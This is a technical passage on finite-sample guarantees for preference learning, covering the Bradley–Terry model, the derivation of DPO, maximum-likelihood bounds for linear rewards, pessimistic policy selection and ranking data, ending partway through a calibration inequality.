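# Finite-sample guarantees for empirical risk minimisation on pairwise preference losses

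## Preference pairs, losses and what a guarantee can promise

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response annotators prefer. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and developers have widely used such comparisons to turn text predictors into assistants.

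Most of these methods are forms of empirical risk minimisation. The developer picks a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each labelled pair, and searches for the model with the lowest average penalty on the available pairs. A finite-sample guarantee is a theorem that bounds some kind of error of the resulting model by an explicit function of n, the number of labelled pairs. The bound holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, if the theorem's assumptions hold. Asymptotic theory, by contrast, describes only what happens as n goes to infinity.

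### The data and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a label that records which response the annotator preferred. The label is random, since two annotators may disagree about the same pair, and p(y≻y′|x) denotes the probability that it favours y. Once the label is known, y_w denotes the winner and y_l the loser, so a data set is a list of n triples (x, y_w, y_l). Theorists usually treat the triples as independent draws from one distribution.

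That distribution depends on where the responses came from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which a model fine-tuned on demonstrations writes both responses and people choose between them. Developers also reuse public data sets, whose responses may come from some other model. In both cases, the labels carry information mainly about responses that the data-collecting model tends to produce. Theorists study this limitation under the name "coverage".

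To get from labels to a training target, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s; the Elo ratings of chess players use the same formula on a different scale. Each response has a scalar score, or reward, r(x,y), and

p(y≻y′|x) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. Only differences matter, so adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every probability unchanged, and labels cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. The model also cannot represent every pattern of preferences, since no set of scores fits annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to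 A.

### Empirical risk and the general form of the loss

Write s(x,y) for the score that a trainable model gives a response, and f for a loss function of one number. The empirical risk is the average

R_n(s) = (1/n) Σ f( s(x_i, y_w,i) − s(x_i, y_l,i) ),

where the sum runs over the n pairs. The quantity inside f is a signed score difference, positive when the model ranks the pair as the annotator did. The population risk R(s) is the expected value of the same loss on a fresh pair from the same distribution. Nobody can compute R(s), because the distribution is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation picks the score with the smallest R_n(s) from a chosen model class, such as all linear functions of some features or all settings of a network's weights, and relies on R_n being close to R.

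The most direct choice of f would be a penalty of 1 for each wrongly ranked pair and 0 otherwise. Gradient methods can't minimise this function because it is flat everywhere except at the jump. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat the common preference losses as convex substitutes for it, called surrogate losses, and require f to slope downwards at zero so that minimising it raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The logistic loss, f(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), meets this condition. It equals 0.69 when the model scores both responses alike, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when the winner trails by 2.

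Fitting a reward model means using this loss with s(x,y) = r(x,y). Since log(1 + e^(−u)) is the same as −log σ(u), the procedure is also maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the logistic loss and takes the score from the language model itself:

s(x,y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy, the model in training, gives to the response. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed model from which training starts, and β is a positive constant. Other choices of f give other methods. For example, a squared loss gives IPO. These averages are defined whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. If it does hold, as Tang and colleagues note, the reward that minimises the population logistic risk equals the true reward up to a constant shift.

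### Deriving DPO

The DPO score looks arbitrary until one sees the problem it solves. Earlier practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fitted a reward r and then looked for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

with y sampled from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses from π. It measures how far the policy has moved, and a larger β holds it closer to the reference.

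Rafailov and colleagues solve this problem exactly and then run the solution backwards. Fix a prompt. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average, over responses from π, of

log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − r(x,y)/β.

Now define a normalising constant Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), summed over all possible responses, and a distribution

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

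With these definitions the average becomes KL(π‖π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy. It reweights the reference model's probability of each response by a factor exponential in the response's reward.

As a recipe this is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

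r(x,y) = β log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only r(x,y) − r(x,y′), both responses share the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is β times the log-ratio difference h:

h = log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − log[ π_r(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ].

Replacing π_r with a trainable policy and putting βh inside the logistic loss gives the DPO objective, which requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

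When β is small, a policy may have to change a great deal to fit modest preferences. Suppose training raises a winner's probability from 0.20 to 0.30 and cuts a loser's from 0.10 to 0.05. Then h = log 3, about 1.1. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the implied preference probability is σ(0.11), or 53%. To express a 73% preference at the same β, the policy must shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. Such factors are possible for long texts, whose individual probabilities are minute.

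The derivation assumes that π_ref gives every response positive probability and that the search covers all policies. Under those conditions, every reward corresponds to some policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, so the change of variables loses no generality. Tang and colleagues extend the equivalence between the two routes to other losses. These results concern global minimisers and do not involve the sample size n, so they do not establish how good a policy a limited network will be after training on 10,000 pairs.

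### Where the error comes from

The usual starting point for that question is a decomposition from Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. The excess risk is the trained model's population risk minus R⋆, the lowest population risk that any function could reach. The decomposition splits this excess risk into three parts.

- Approximation error is the gap between R⋆ and the best population risk within the model class. Enlarging the class reduces it.
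- Estimation error is the further loss from minimising the average over n pairs in place of the expectation. It falls as n grows and typically rises with the size of the class.
- Optimisation error is the loss from stopping before the empirical minimum. Longer training reduces it, at a cost in computing time.

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) further divide the approximation error for DPO into error from the limits of the network and error from the part of human preference that no difference of scores can reproduce.

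Finite-sample theory mostly deals with estimation error. This error is hard to bound because the learned score depends on the same pairs used to measure its empirical risk, so R_n tends to underestimate its population risk. The standard remedy is to control the largest gap between R_n and R over the entire class. If that gap is at most Δ, the learned model's population risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most Δ, and the empirical risk of the best model in the class exceeds its population risk by at most Δ. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, state the resulting bound in its current form: excess risk is at most the approximation error, plus 2Δ, plus the amount by which the trained model's empirical risk exceeds the minimum in the class. For classes with d linear parameters and a bounded, Lipschitz loss, Bottou and Bousquet give an average Δ of at most a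 constant times √(d/n). At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many pairs. Under more favourable conditions, the rate improves to roughly d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

This picture fits neural networks less well. Jiao and colleagues point out that many analyses assume an exact empirical minimiser, which sets the optimisation error to zero.

### Four quantities that a theorem may bound

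Papers on preference learning all speak of error, but they bound different things.

- Parameter error is the distance between learned and true parameters, in a model where true parameters exist. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, measure it in a norm weighted by the data. Without its regularisation term, this norm is the root-mean-square error in the score differences of the n observed pairs.
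- Excess risk is the population risk of the learned model minus the lowest achievable, either by any function or within the class.
- Ranking accuracy is the share of fresh pairs on which the sign of the score difference agrees with the label. Wills and colleagues call it contextual preference accuracy and give half credit for ties.
- Policy suboptimality is the true expected reward of a comparison policy, often the best one, minus that of the learned policy.

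Users of the model care most about policy suboptimality, but the easiest theorems to prove concern the other three quantities. Turning a guarantee on one quantity into a guarantee on another requires a separate argument.

A bound on parameter error converts easily into a bound on excess risk if the Bradley–Terry model holds and new pairs come from the same distribution, because the excess logistic risk is at most one eighth of the expected squared error in the score difference. But a data-weighted norm ignores any direction in which the observed pairs do not differ. If the two answers in every sampled pair are equally long, the estimated weight on length can be badly wrong without increasing the error in that norm, and the mistake will affect predictions for a new pair of unequal length. When the model class is wrong, an estimate can also be very close to the best parameters in the class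 while its excess risk over all functions stays large.

Excess risk is also hard to interpret. Suppose annotators favour the better response 70% of the time on every pair. A perfect predictor then has a logistic risk of 0.611, and a model that scores all responses equally has 0.693. The difference is only 0.082, so a theorem that caps the excess risk at 0.1 doesn't guarantee that a model does better than scoring all responses equally.

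A low excess risk also does not mean that the model orders pairs correctly. Suppose p is 0.51 on every pair and the model predicts 0.49. Its excess risk is only 0.0008, yet it ranks every pair against the majority. Its accuracy is 49% instead of the achievable 51%, a small loss because the majorities are narrow. A calibration inequality, which converts excess risk into lost accuracy, makes this relationship precise, but it cannot guarantee that a model with small excess risk orders near-ties correctly.

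The widest gap is between ranking accuracy and policy suboptimality. Accuracy is averaged over the pairs that the data-collecting policy produces, but a trained policy may concentrate on a few responses that were rare in the data. For example, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons among three responses might match A against B 9,999 times and A against C once. If C wins its only comparison by luck, maximum likelihood gives C the highest score allowed. The ranking is wrong on about one pair in 10,000, but a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response chooses C every time. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a construction with four possible responses, the policy that follows the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above 1, even though the parameter error in the data-weighted norm goes to zero as n grows.

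DPO adds a complication because it scores a response by its probability under the policy relative to the reference. Suppose a preferred response falls from probability 0.010 under the reference to 0.009 under the policy, while its rival falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The ratio of the preferred response's probability to its rival's has risen, so the pair counts as correctly ranked. Yet the worse response is still more than five times as likely, and the 0.051 of probability the two have lost has gone to responses that the label does not cover. Wills and colleagues therefore do not treat ranking accuracy as evidence that generated responses have improved.

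In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) distinguish two measures of policy suboptimality, the gap in reward alone and the gap in the KL-regularised objective that RLHF and DPO optimise. Their bounds on the reward gap contain a term of order β times the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. More data does not shrink this term when β is fixed.

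### What one label per pair can establish

How many labels does it take to learn a single preference probability, with no modelling assumption at all? Collect m independent labels on one pair and let p̂ be the fraction that favour y. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large error:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

To get an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, we set t = 0.05 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. This gives m ≥ log(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or 738 labels. An error below 0.01 would require about 18,400. The inequality is conservative, and the usual normal approximation reduces the first figure to about 385, which is still the same order of magnitude.

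Preference data sets have far fewer labels per pair than this. For one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 film-review openings and formed all six pairs per opening, giving 150,000 pairs, which a classifier labelled. Estimating every pair separately would take about 110 million human votes. Real pairs usually have one label, and with m = 1 Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 1.36 on a quantity between 0 and 1.

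Better statistical methods cannot remove the need for assumptions about the distribution. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, showed that when no input ever repeats, confidence intervals for a label probability that are valid for every distribution do not shrink to zero width, however large n becomes. If the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, her bound gives a 95% interval an average width of at least 0.95, so the interval provides almost no information.

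Text is discrete, so inputs could in principle repeat. Let M be the number of distinct inputs that together account for most of the probability. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that intervals can become narrow only if M is well below n², and that the best width then scales as M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With n = 10,000 labels, the threshold is 100 million distinct pairs, so M can be larger than n. But the method estimates error from inputs that occur at least twice, and a data set with one label per pair has none. For open-ended prompts with two freely sampled, paragraph-length responses, M would normally be far above n² anyway.

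So any useful guarantee has to rely on structure that pairs share. The Bradley–Terry model supplies some of it. Four responses to a prompt form six pairs, but their scores have only three free differences. The model does not connect different prompts, so the theory also assumes that scores depend on a limited set of features common to all prompts and responses. With d such features and a linear reward, Zhu and colleagues obtain a parameter error of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n) with probability 1 − δ, for rewards and features of bounded size. This bound does not depend on the number of distinct pairs, and each label informs the estimates for all other pairs, provided the rewards really are linear in those features.

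## Fitting a linear reward by maximum likelihood

The most complete finite-sample theory of preference learning, by Zhu and colleagues, covers rewards that are linear in known features:

r(x,y) = θ⋆ᵀφ(x,y).

Here φ(x,y) is a list of d numbers describing a prompt x and a response y, and θ⋆ is an unknown vector of d weights. For a language model, φ would usually be the output of the pretrained network without its last layer, so training fits only a new final layer. The theory assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that every feature vector has length at most L, that θ⋆ has length at most B, and that the entries of θ⋆ sum to zero.

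### From the loss to a bound on the weights

For each labelled pair, let z_i = φ(x_i, y_w,i) − φ(x_i, y_l,i) be the winner's features minus the loser's. The logistic loss becomes

ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−θᵀz_i)),

which is the negative log-likelihood of the labels divided by n. Its matrix of second derivatives is

∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ σ(θᵀz_i) σ(−θᵀz_i) z_i z_iᵀ.

The second derivative of ℓ along any direction v is an average of the squares (vᵀz_i)² with positive weights. It is never negative, so ℓ is convex and every local minimum is global. An ordinary solver can therefore find the minimum, and the analysis can ignore optimisation error. The loss is not convex for deep score models.

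To show that the minimiser θ̂ lies near θ⋆, the proof also needs a lower limit on the curvature. The weight σ(u)σ(−u) is 1/4 at u = 0 and shrinks as the score difference u moves away from zero. Since L and B limit the score differences, the weight never falls below some positive number γ. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆ for the error and Σ_D = (1/n) Σ z_i z_iᵀ for the data matrix. Then

ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ⋆) + ∇ℓ(θ⋆)ᵀΔ + (γ/2) ΔᵀΣ_DΔ.

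But θ̂ minimises the loss, so ℓ(θ̂) is at most ℓ(θ⋆), which leaves

(γ/2) ΔᵀΣ_DΔ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ⋆)ᵀΔ.

A large error therefore requires a large gradient at the true weights. That gradient consists entirely of label noise: each pair contributes its feature difference times the gap between the recorded label and its probability, and the gap averages zero. Over n independent labels the contributions mostly cancel. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared size of the gradient is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, measured in the norm that belongs to the inverse of the data matrix. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues:

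‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_{Σ_D+λI} ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

The symbols have the following meanings.

- The left-hand side is the square root of Δᵀ(Σ_D + λI)Δ. With λ = 0 it is the root-mean-square error in the score differences of the observed pairs.
- n is the number of labelled pairs, d the number of features and δ the permitted probability of failure.
- λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible when the pairs leave some direction unexplored. It costs λB² on the right. Setting λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) makes the two terms equal, so the bound grows by a factor of only √2.
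- C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. When Σ_D is invertible and λ = 0, keeping track of the constants in the argument above shows that C = √3 is enough.

The lemma treats the prompts and responses as fixed and only the labels as random, so the pairs may come from any policy, provided nobody chose them by looking at the labels.

The linear assumption matters more. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that a linear layer on a frozen network satisfies the assumption only if the true reward is linear in that network's features. Otherwise, there is an approximation error that more labels may not remove. The bound also does not automatically cover networks whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues prove a version for smooth nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term that stays fixed as n grows.

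### The cost of a wide reward range

Lemma 3.1 defines the curvature constant as

γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

Here γ = σ(LB)σ(−LB), so 1/γ² is about 26 at LB = 1 and about 22,600 at LB = 5. Raising LB from 1 to 5 therefore multiplies the required sample size by about 875.

The exponent should be 2LB. If feature vectors have length at most L, the difference of two such vectors can have length 2L, and the score difference can reach 2LB. Zhu and colleagues state the lemma with LB but use 2LB in the proof, and Latham and Moharrami restate the result with 2LB. With this exponent, increasing LB from 1 to 5 raises 1/γ² from about 91 to about 485 million.

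The table below starts from the largest possible score difference to avoid the ambiguity. The last column gives the number of pairs at which the bound falls to a root-mean-square error of 0.5, for d = 100, 95% confidence, C = √3 and λ = 0.

| Largest score difference | Highest preference probability | 1/γ² | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 26 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 88% | 91 | 112,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 22,600 | 28 million |
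| 10 | 99.995% | 485 million | 600 billion |

With 10,000 pairs and score differences up to 5, the bound on the error is 26. For any pair, the score differences given by two weight vectors in the class differ by at most 10, so the theorem is true but gives no information about the error at that sample size.

Part of this loss of accuracy is real, because the favourite nearly always wins on a lopsided pair and the label therefore carries little information. At a score difference of 10, an upset happens about once in 22,000 comparisons. In 10,000 comparisons there is a 64% chance of seeing no upset, and maximum likelihood then pushes the score difference to the largest value allowed. If every pair has the same score difference u, standard large-sample theory gives the estimate a variance of (2 + e^u + e^(−u))/n, which is 1/(γn). The lemma has an extra factor of 1/γ, giving 1/(γ²n), because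 its proof caps the label noise at a constant, although on lopsided pairs the noise shrinks along with the curvature.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor to the conversion from probabilities to rewards. Preference data give accurate estimates of probabilities, but the error in a reward difference is roughly the error in the probability divided by the slope of σ. At a reward difference of 5, the slope is about 1/150, so an error of 0.001 in the probability becomes an error of about 0.15 in the reward difference.

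Their remedy, an algorithm called SE-POPO, is to choose more informative comparisons. It draws one response from the policy in training and the other from a rival policy, which it periodically replaces with a better one. As the rival improves, comparisons with the best responses become closer to even. The number of labels needed to reach a given policy suboptimality then grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially. Ignoring constants, the seventh power is smaller than 1/γ² only once the range passes 6 or 7. The proof also assumes that preference probabilities are themselves linear in known features.

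SE-POPO needs fresh labels during training, so it does not help a developer with a fixed data set. For such data, the factor has been reduced but not removed. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), which studies a related online problem, replaces the worst-case curvature with the curvature near the true parameter, under a condition on how fast the curvature can change. Such a bound is much better when most pairs are closely matched, but the information limit for lopsided pairs remains.

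### One free score per response

The simplest linear model gives each response its own score. The d features are then indicators of the responses, and each z_i has one entry of +1 and one of −1. Σ_D is the Laplacian matrix of a graph whose nodes are the responses and whose edges join pairs of responses compared in the data.

The comparison graph must be connected. If it splits into two groups with no comparisons between them, adding 1 to every score in one group does not change the preference probability of any compared pair, so no amount of data within the groups can place them on a common scale. If every response had its own free score, the responses to each prompt would be disconnected from those to every other prompt, which is why the theory relies on shared features. With shared features, the corresponding requirement is that the feature differences span all d dimensions.

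For a connected graph, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves upper bounds on the error of maximum likelihood and lower bounds that hold for every estimator. In the data-weighted norm, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is of order d/n whatever the shape of the graph, with constants that depend on the score range. The range must be finite because, if scores can be arbitrarily large, the better response always has some chance of winning every comparison, and the data then cannot distinguish the true scores from the same scores multiplied by a million.

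The error in Euclidean distance depends on the shape of the comparison graph. Shah and colleagues bound the squared error, summed over all d scores, by a constant times d/(μn), where μ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D. This eigenvalue is small when the graph has a bottleneck. The error is of order d²/n, the best possible, when every response is compared with every other, and also for a star, in which every response is compared only with one central response. For a path, in which each response is compared only with its neighbours, small errors accumulate from one link to the next, and the total is between d³/n and d⁴/n. With 100 responses and 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, the total squared error is about 1 for the star and at least 100 for the path.

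The star graph works under the Bradley–Terry model because a response's probability of beating the centre determines its reward relative to the centre. Under the noisy-sorting model, the better response wins with a fixed probability however much better it is, so comparisons with the centre show only whether a response is better or worse than the centre. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that connectedness is then no longer enough for consistent estimation, which is impossible on graphs with large sets of responses that are never compared with one another, such as stars.

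### Four responses that defeat the greedy policy

The greedy policy always chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which this policy loses at least 0.1 in expectation for every n above 1. The example has one prompt, four possible responses and true weights θ⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
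| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The data contain n − 1 comparisons of A with B and a single comparison of B with C. The features of A and B differ only in the second entry, so the repeated comparison gives an accurate estimate of the second weight. Only the one label from comparing B with C provides information about the first weight, however large n is.

C is better than B by 1, but B wins their only comparison with probability σ(−1), about 27%. When B wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive. The features of A and D differ only in the first entry, as do those of B and C, so A's estimated reward is then higher than D's, and B's is higher than C's. The greedy policy must therefore choose A or B, whose true reward is at least 1 lower than D's.

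The published proof of the 0.1 bound uses a concentration step that requires n above 500, but a direct calculation also covers small samples. Given that B has won, the first weight is positive unless A beats B in an improbably large share of their comparisons, which has a probability of at most about 2% for any n. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 at every sample size.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

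The estimate fails here because it treats a reward inferred from one label like a reward inferred from thousands. Lemma 3.1 makes the difference measurable. If f is the right-hand side of the lemma, the estimated reward of a response with features φ is wrong by at most f times

√( φᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹φ ).

This factor is small for directions that the data cover well and large for those they hardly touch. The pessimistic maximum-likelihood estimator subtracts the product from the estimated reward and picks the policy with the highest remainder. For a policy π with average features φ_π over prompts, the pessimistic value is

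Ĵ(π) = θ̂ᵀ(φ_π − v) − f · √( (φ_π − v)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹(φ_π − v) ).

The deduction includes a fixed vector v because labels depend only on differences between rewards. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second weight, because their first entries are equal. With v = 0, the deduction for the response (1, 1) therefore grows without limit as λ goes to zero. With v = (1, 0), the shared first entry cancels and the factor is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

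In the four-response example, the factor is close to 1 for D and about √n for A and B. Since f shrinks like 1/√n, the deduction for D disappears as n grows, while the deductions for A and B stay roughly constant. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses C or D and loses at most 0.1. With the constants above, however, D's deduction drops below its true reward of 0.1 only after more than 100,000 comparisons, and until then the policy usually chooses C.

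The general guarantee, Theorem 3.2, follows in three steps. Let π⋆ be the best policy and π̂ the pessimistic choice. With probability 1 − δ, the pessimistic value of every policy lies below its true value, up to a shift common to all policies. Since π̂ has the highest pessimistic value, its true value is at least the pessimistic value of π⋆. So the loss is at most the gap between the true and pessimistic values of π⋆ itself, which gives

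policy suboptimality ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ) · √( (φ_π⋆ − v)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹(φ_π⋆ − v) ).

The last factor measures how well the data cover the best policy. The data need not cover other policies well, because pessimism only makes poorly covered policies less attractive. The same inequality holds with any other comparison policy in place of π⋆.

No method can have a much better dependence on n, d or coverage. Let Λ be an upper limit on the coverage factor of the best policy. Zhu and colleagues show that for Λ ≥ 2, d > 6 and n above a constant times dΛ², every method falls short of the best policy by at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem. Their construction has d/3 unrelated prompts with three responses each. At each prompt, either of two responses may be the best, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involves the response whose reward is uncertain. The lower bound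 has no exponential factor, so it matches the upper bound only for a fixed reward range.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated the four-response example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. As the number of comparisons grew, the error of maximum likelihood in the data-weighted norm fell, but the loss of its greedy policy did not. The loss of the pessimistic policy did fall. The exact pessimistic deduction is not practical for a neural reward model, and they regard the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy as a rough substitute. Pessimism also extends to general policy classes.

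### Rankings and dependent pairs

Annotators often rank K responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. The usual model for such data is the Plackett–Luce model, which builds the ranking from the top down. It picks a response with probability proportional to e^(reward), removes it, and repeats with the rest. For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model.

A developer can maximise the likelihood of whole rankings, or split each ranking of K responses into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and apply the ordinary pairwise loss. OpenAI used the split for InstructGPT. Both methods estimate the true weights, since the Plackett–Luce model implies the Bradley–Terry probability for any two responses.

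The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the label on A and C is already determined. One unusual judgement about a single response also affects all K − 1 pairs that contain it. Rankings of different prompts can be independent, so the sample size must be the number of rankings. Zhu and colleagues prove that the split estimator satisfies the same bound as Lemma 3.1 with the exponent 2LB, where n is the number of rankings and Σ_D averages over all their pairs. Replacing n with nK(K−1)/2 would overstate the evidence. The dependence also means that a held-out set should contain whole prompts, since pairs from a prompt used in training make the test too easy.

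Ranking more responses adds information, but much less than the number of extra pairs suggests. When all K responses are equally good, the large-sample variance of the split estimator is (K + 1)/3 times what it would be with independent labels on the same pairs. In this case, the six pairs from a ranking of four responses carry as much information as 3.6 independently labelled pairs, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry as much as about 11.

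Splitting also wastes some of the information in the ranking, so in large samples it has a larger variance than maximum likelihood on whole rankings. When the responses are equally good, the split is 94% as efficient for K = 4 and 88% for K = 9, so the developer would need about 6% or 14% more rankings to compensate. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues also found that using whole rankings did better, by a wider margin at K = 9 than at K = 4. Their finite-sample bound is worse for whole rankings, with an additional factor of K⁴, but they attribute this factor to a loose proof.

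Statisticians had met dependent pairs earlier in ranking problems. In *Ranking and Empirical Minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008) studied n independent items, each with its own outcome, and a loss averaged over all n(n−1)/2 pairs of items. Such an average is a U-statistic. Wassily Hoeffding had shown that it can be computed by shuffling the items, cutting the list into n/2 disjoint pairs, averaging the loss over those pairs, and then averaging over all shuffles. The pairs within one shuffle are independent, and averaging over shuffles does not weaken the bound on large deviations. The usual guarantees therefore hold with n/2 in place of the sample size. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs, but the guarantee this gives is only as strong as one for 500 independent pairs. Clémençon and colleagues also separated out the part of the U-statistic that comes from interactions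 between items, which shrinks faster than the rest, and obtained faster rates when the labels are not too noisy.

The same device works within a single prompt. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward and sorting the results gives a Plackett–Luce ranking. If the K responses are independent draws from one policy, the prompt's average pairwise loss is therefore a U-statistic of K independent items. More responses reduce the noise within that prompt, but for performance on new prompts, only more prompts reduce the error from sampling the prompts themselves.

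### A policy bound when the rewards are known

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also uses prompts as the unit of analysis, but it bounds the policy's error directly, without estimating a reward first. Its policies multiply the reference policy by exp(θᵀφ(x,y)) and normalise, as in the derivation of DPO, where the exponent is r(x,y)/β. Training maximises the KL-regularised objective averaged over n prompts.

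The proof uses algorithmic stability. A training method is stable if replacing one training prompt changes the objective at any prompt only slightly. A stable method cannot fit the peculiarities of individual prompts, so its average objective on the training prompts must be close to its average on new ones. Li and colleagues show that, with high probability, the suboptimality in the KL-regularised objective is at most of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

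This result assumes that the true reward of every response is available, so it uses no preference labels and avoids the noise that dominates Lemma 3.1. The same weights θ⋆ are optimal for every prompt, and the gradient of the training objective is V(θ)(θ⋆ − θ), where V(θ) is the average covariance of the features under the policy. If V(θ) is invertible for every permitted θ, training recovers θ⋆ exactly from a finite number of prompts, which no estimator based on noisy labels can do.

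When the prompts do not span all directions, the n^(−1/2) bound relies on an assumption called feature coverage. It requires the features of every possible prompt and response to lie in the span of the training covariance, except for a remainder whose length shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The training data can still miss directions that never occur in any of these features. Pessimistic maximum likelihood, by contrast, requires good coverage of only one comparison policy.

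The bound of Li and colleagues depends on the number of directions the features use, although they describe its rate as free of the dimension d. Its constant contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of V. Features of bounded length have bounded total variance, so if that variance is spread over k directions, the smallest positive eigenvalue is at most the total divided by k. The squared constant therefore grows at least in proportion to k, and the bound scales no better than √(k/n). This resembles the √(d/n) of the maximum-likelihood theory, with k in place of d.

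The stability analysis also covers training that stops before the optimum. After T steps, the suboptimality is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) for full gradient ascent and T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) for the stochastic version, which uses one prompt at a time. Reducing the optimisation term to the size of the sampling term therefore takes about n² full gradient steps or n⁴ stochastic steps. For 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ or 10¹⁶ steps, far more than any practical run. The guarantee applies to the iterate with the smallest full gradient, not the last one. A developer who learns the reward from preference labels would also have to add the error of that reward, which depends on the label noise and the constant γ.

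## From low DPO loss to correct rankings

The theory for linear rewards measures error as the distance between the estimated and true weights. That distance means little for a language model trained with DPO, because many settings of its billions of weights produce the same probabilities. The more useful question is whether a low logistic loss implies that the model ranks new pairs correctly.

The population risk gives a crude bound on the share of pairs that the model ties or ranks against the label. On each such pair, the signed score difference is at most zero, so the logistic loss is at least log 2, about 0.693. The share of such pairs therefore cannot exceed the population risk divided by 0.693. With a risk of 0.07, the model disagrees with at most about 10% of fresh labels. But if 70% of the labels for each pair favour the same response, even a perfect predictor has a risk of 0.611,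 and the bound allows an error rate of 88%, although the true rate is 30%. A better inequality has to compare the model's risk with the lowest achievable risk.

### The calibration inequality

Wills and colleagues provide such a comparison for contextual preference accuracy, their version of ranking accuracy. Under DPO, a pair counts as correct when the policy gives the preferred response better odds against its rival than the reference policy did. Write A(s) for the accuracy of a score s, and A⋆ for the highest accuracy any function could reach. A⋆ is the average of max(p, 1 − p), because the ideal predictor always sides with the majority. The calibration inequality is

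A⋆ − A(s) ≤ √( 2 (R(s) − R⋆) ),

where R⋆ is again the lowest logistic risk that any function could reach.

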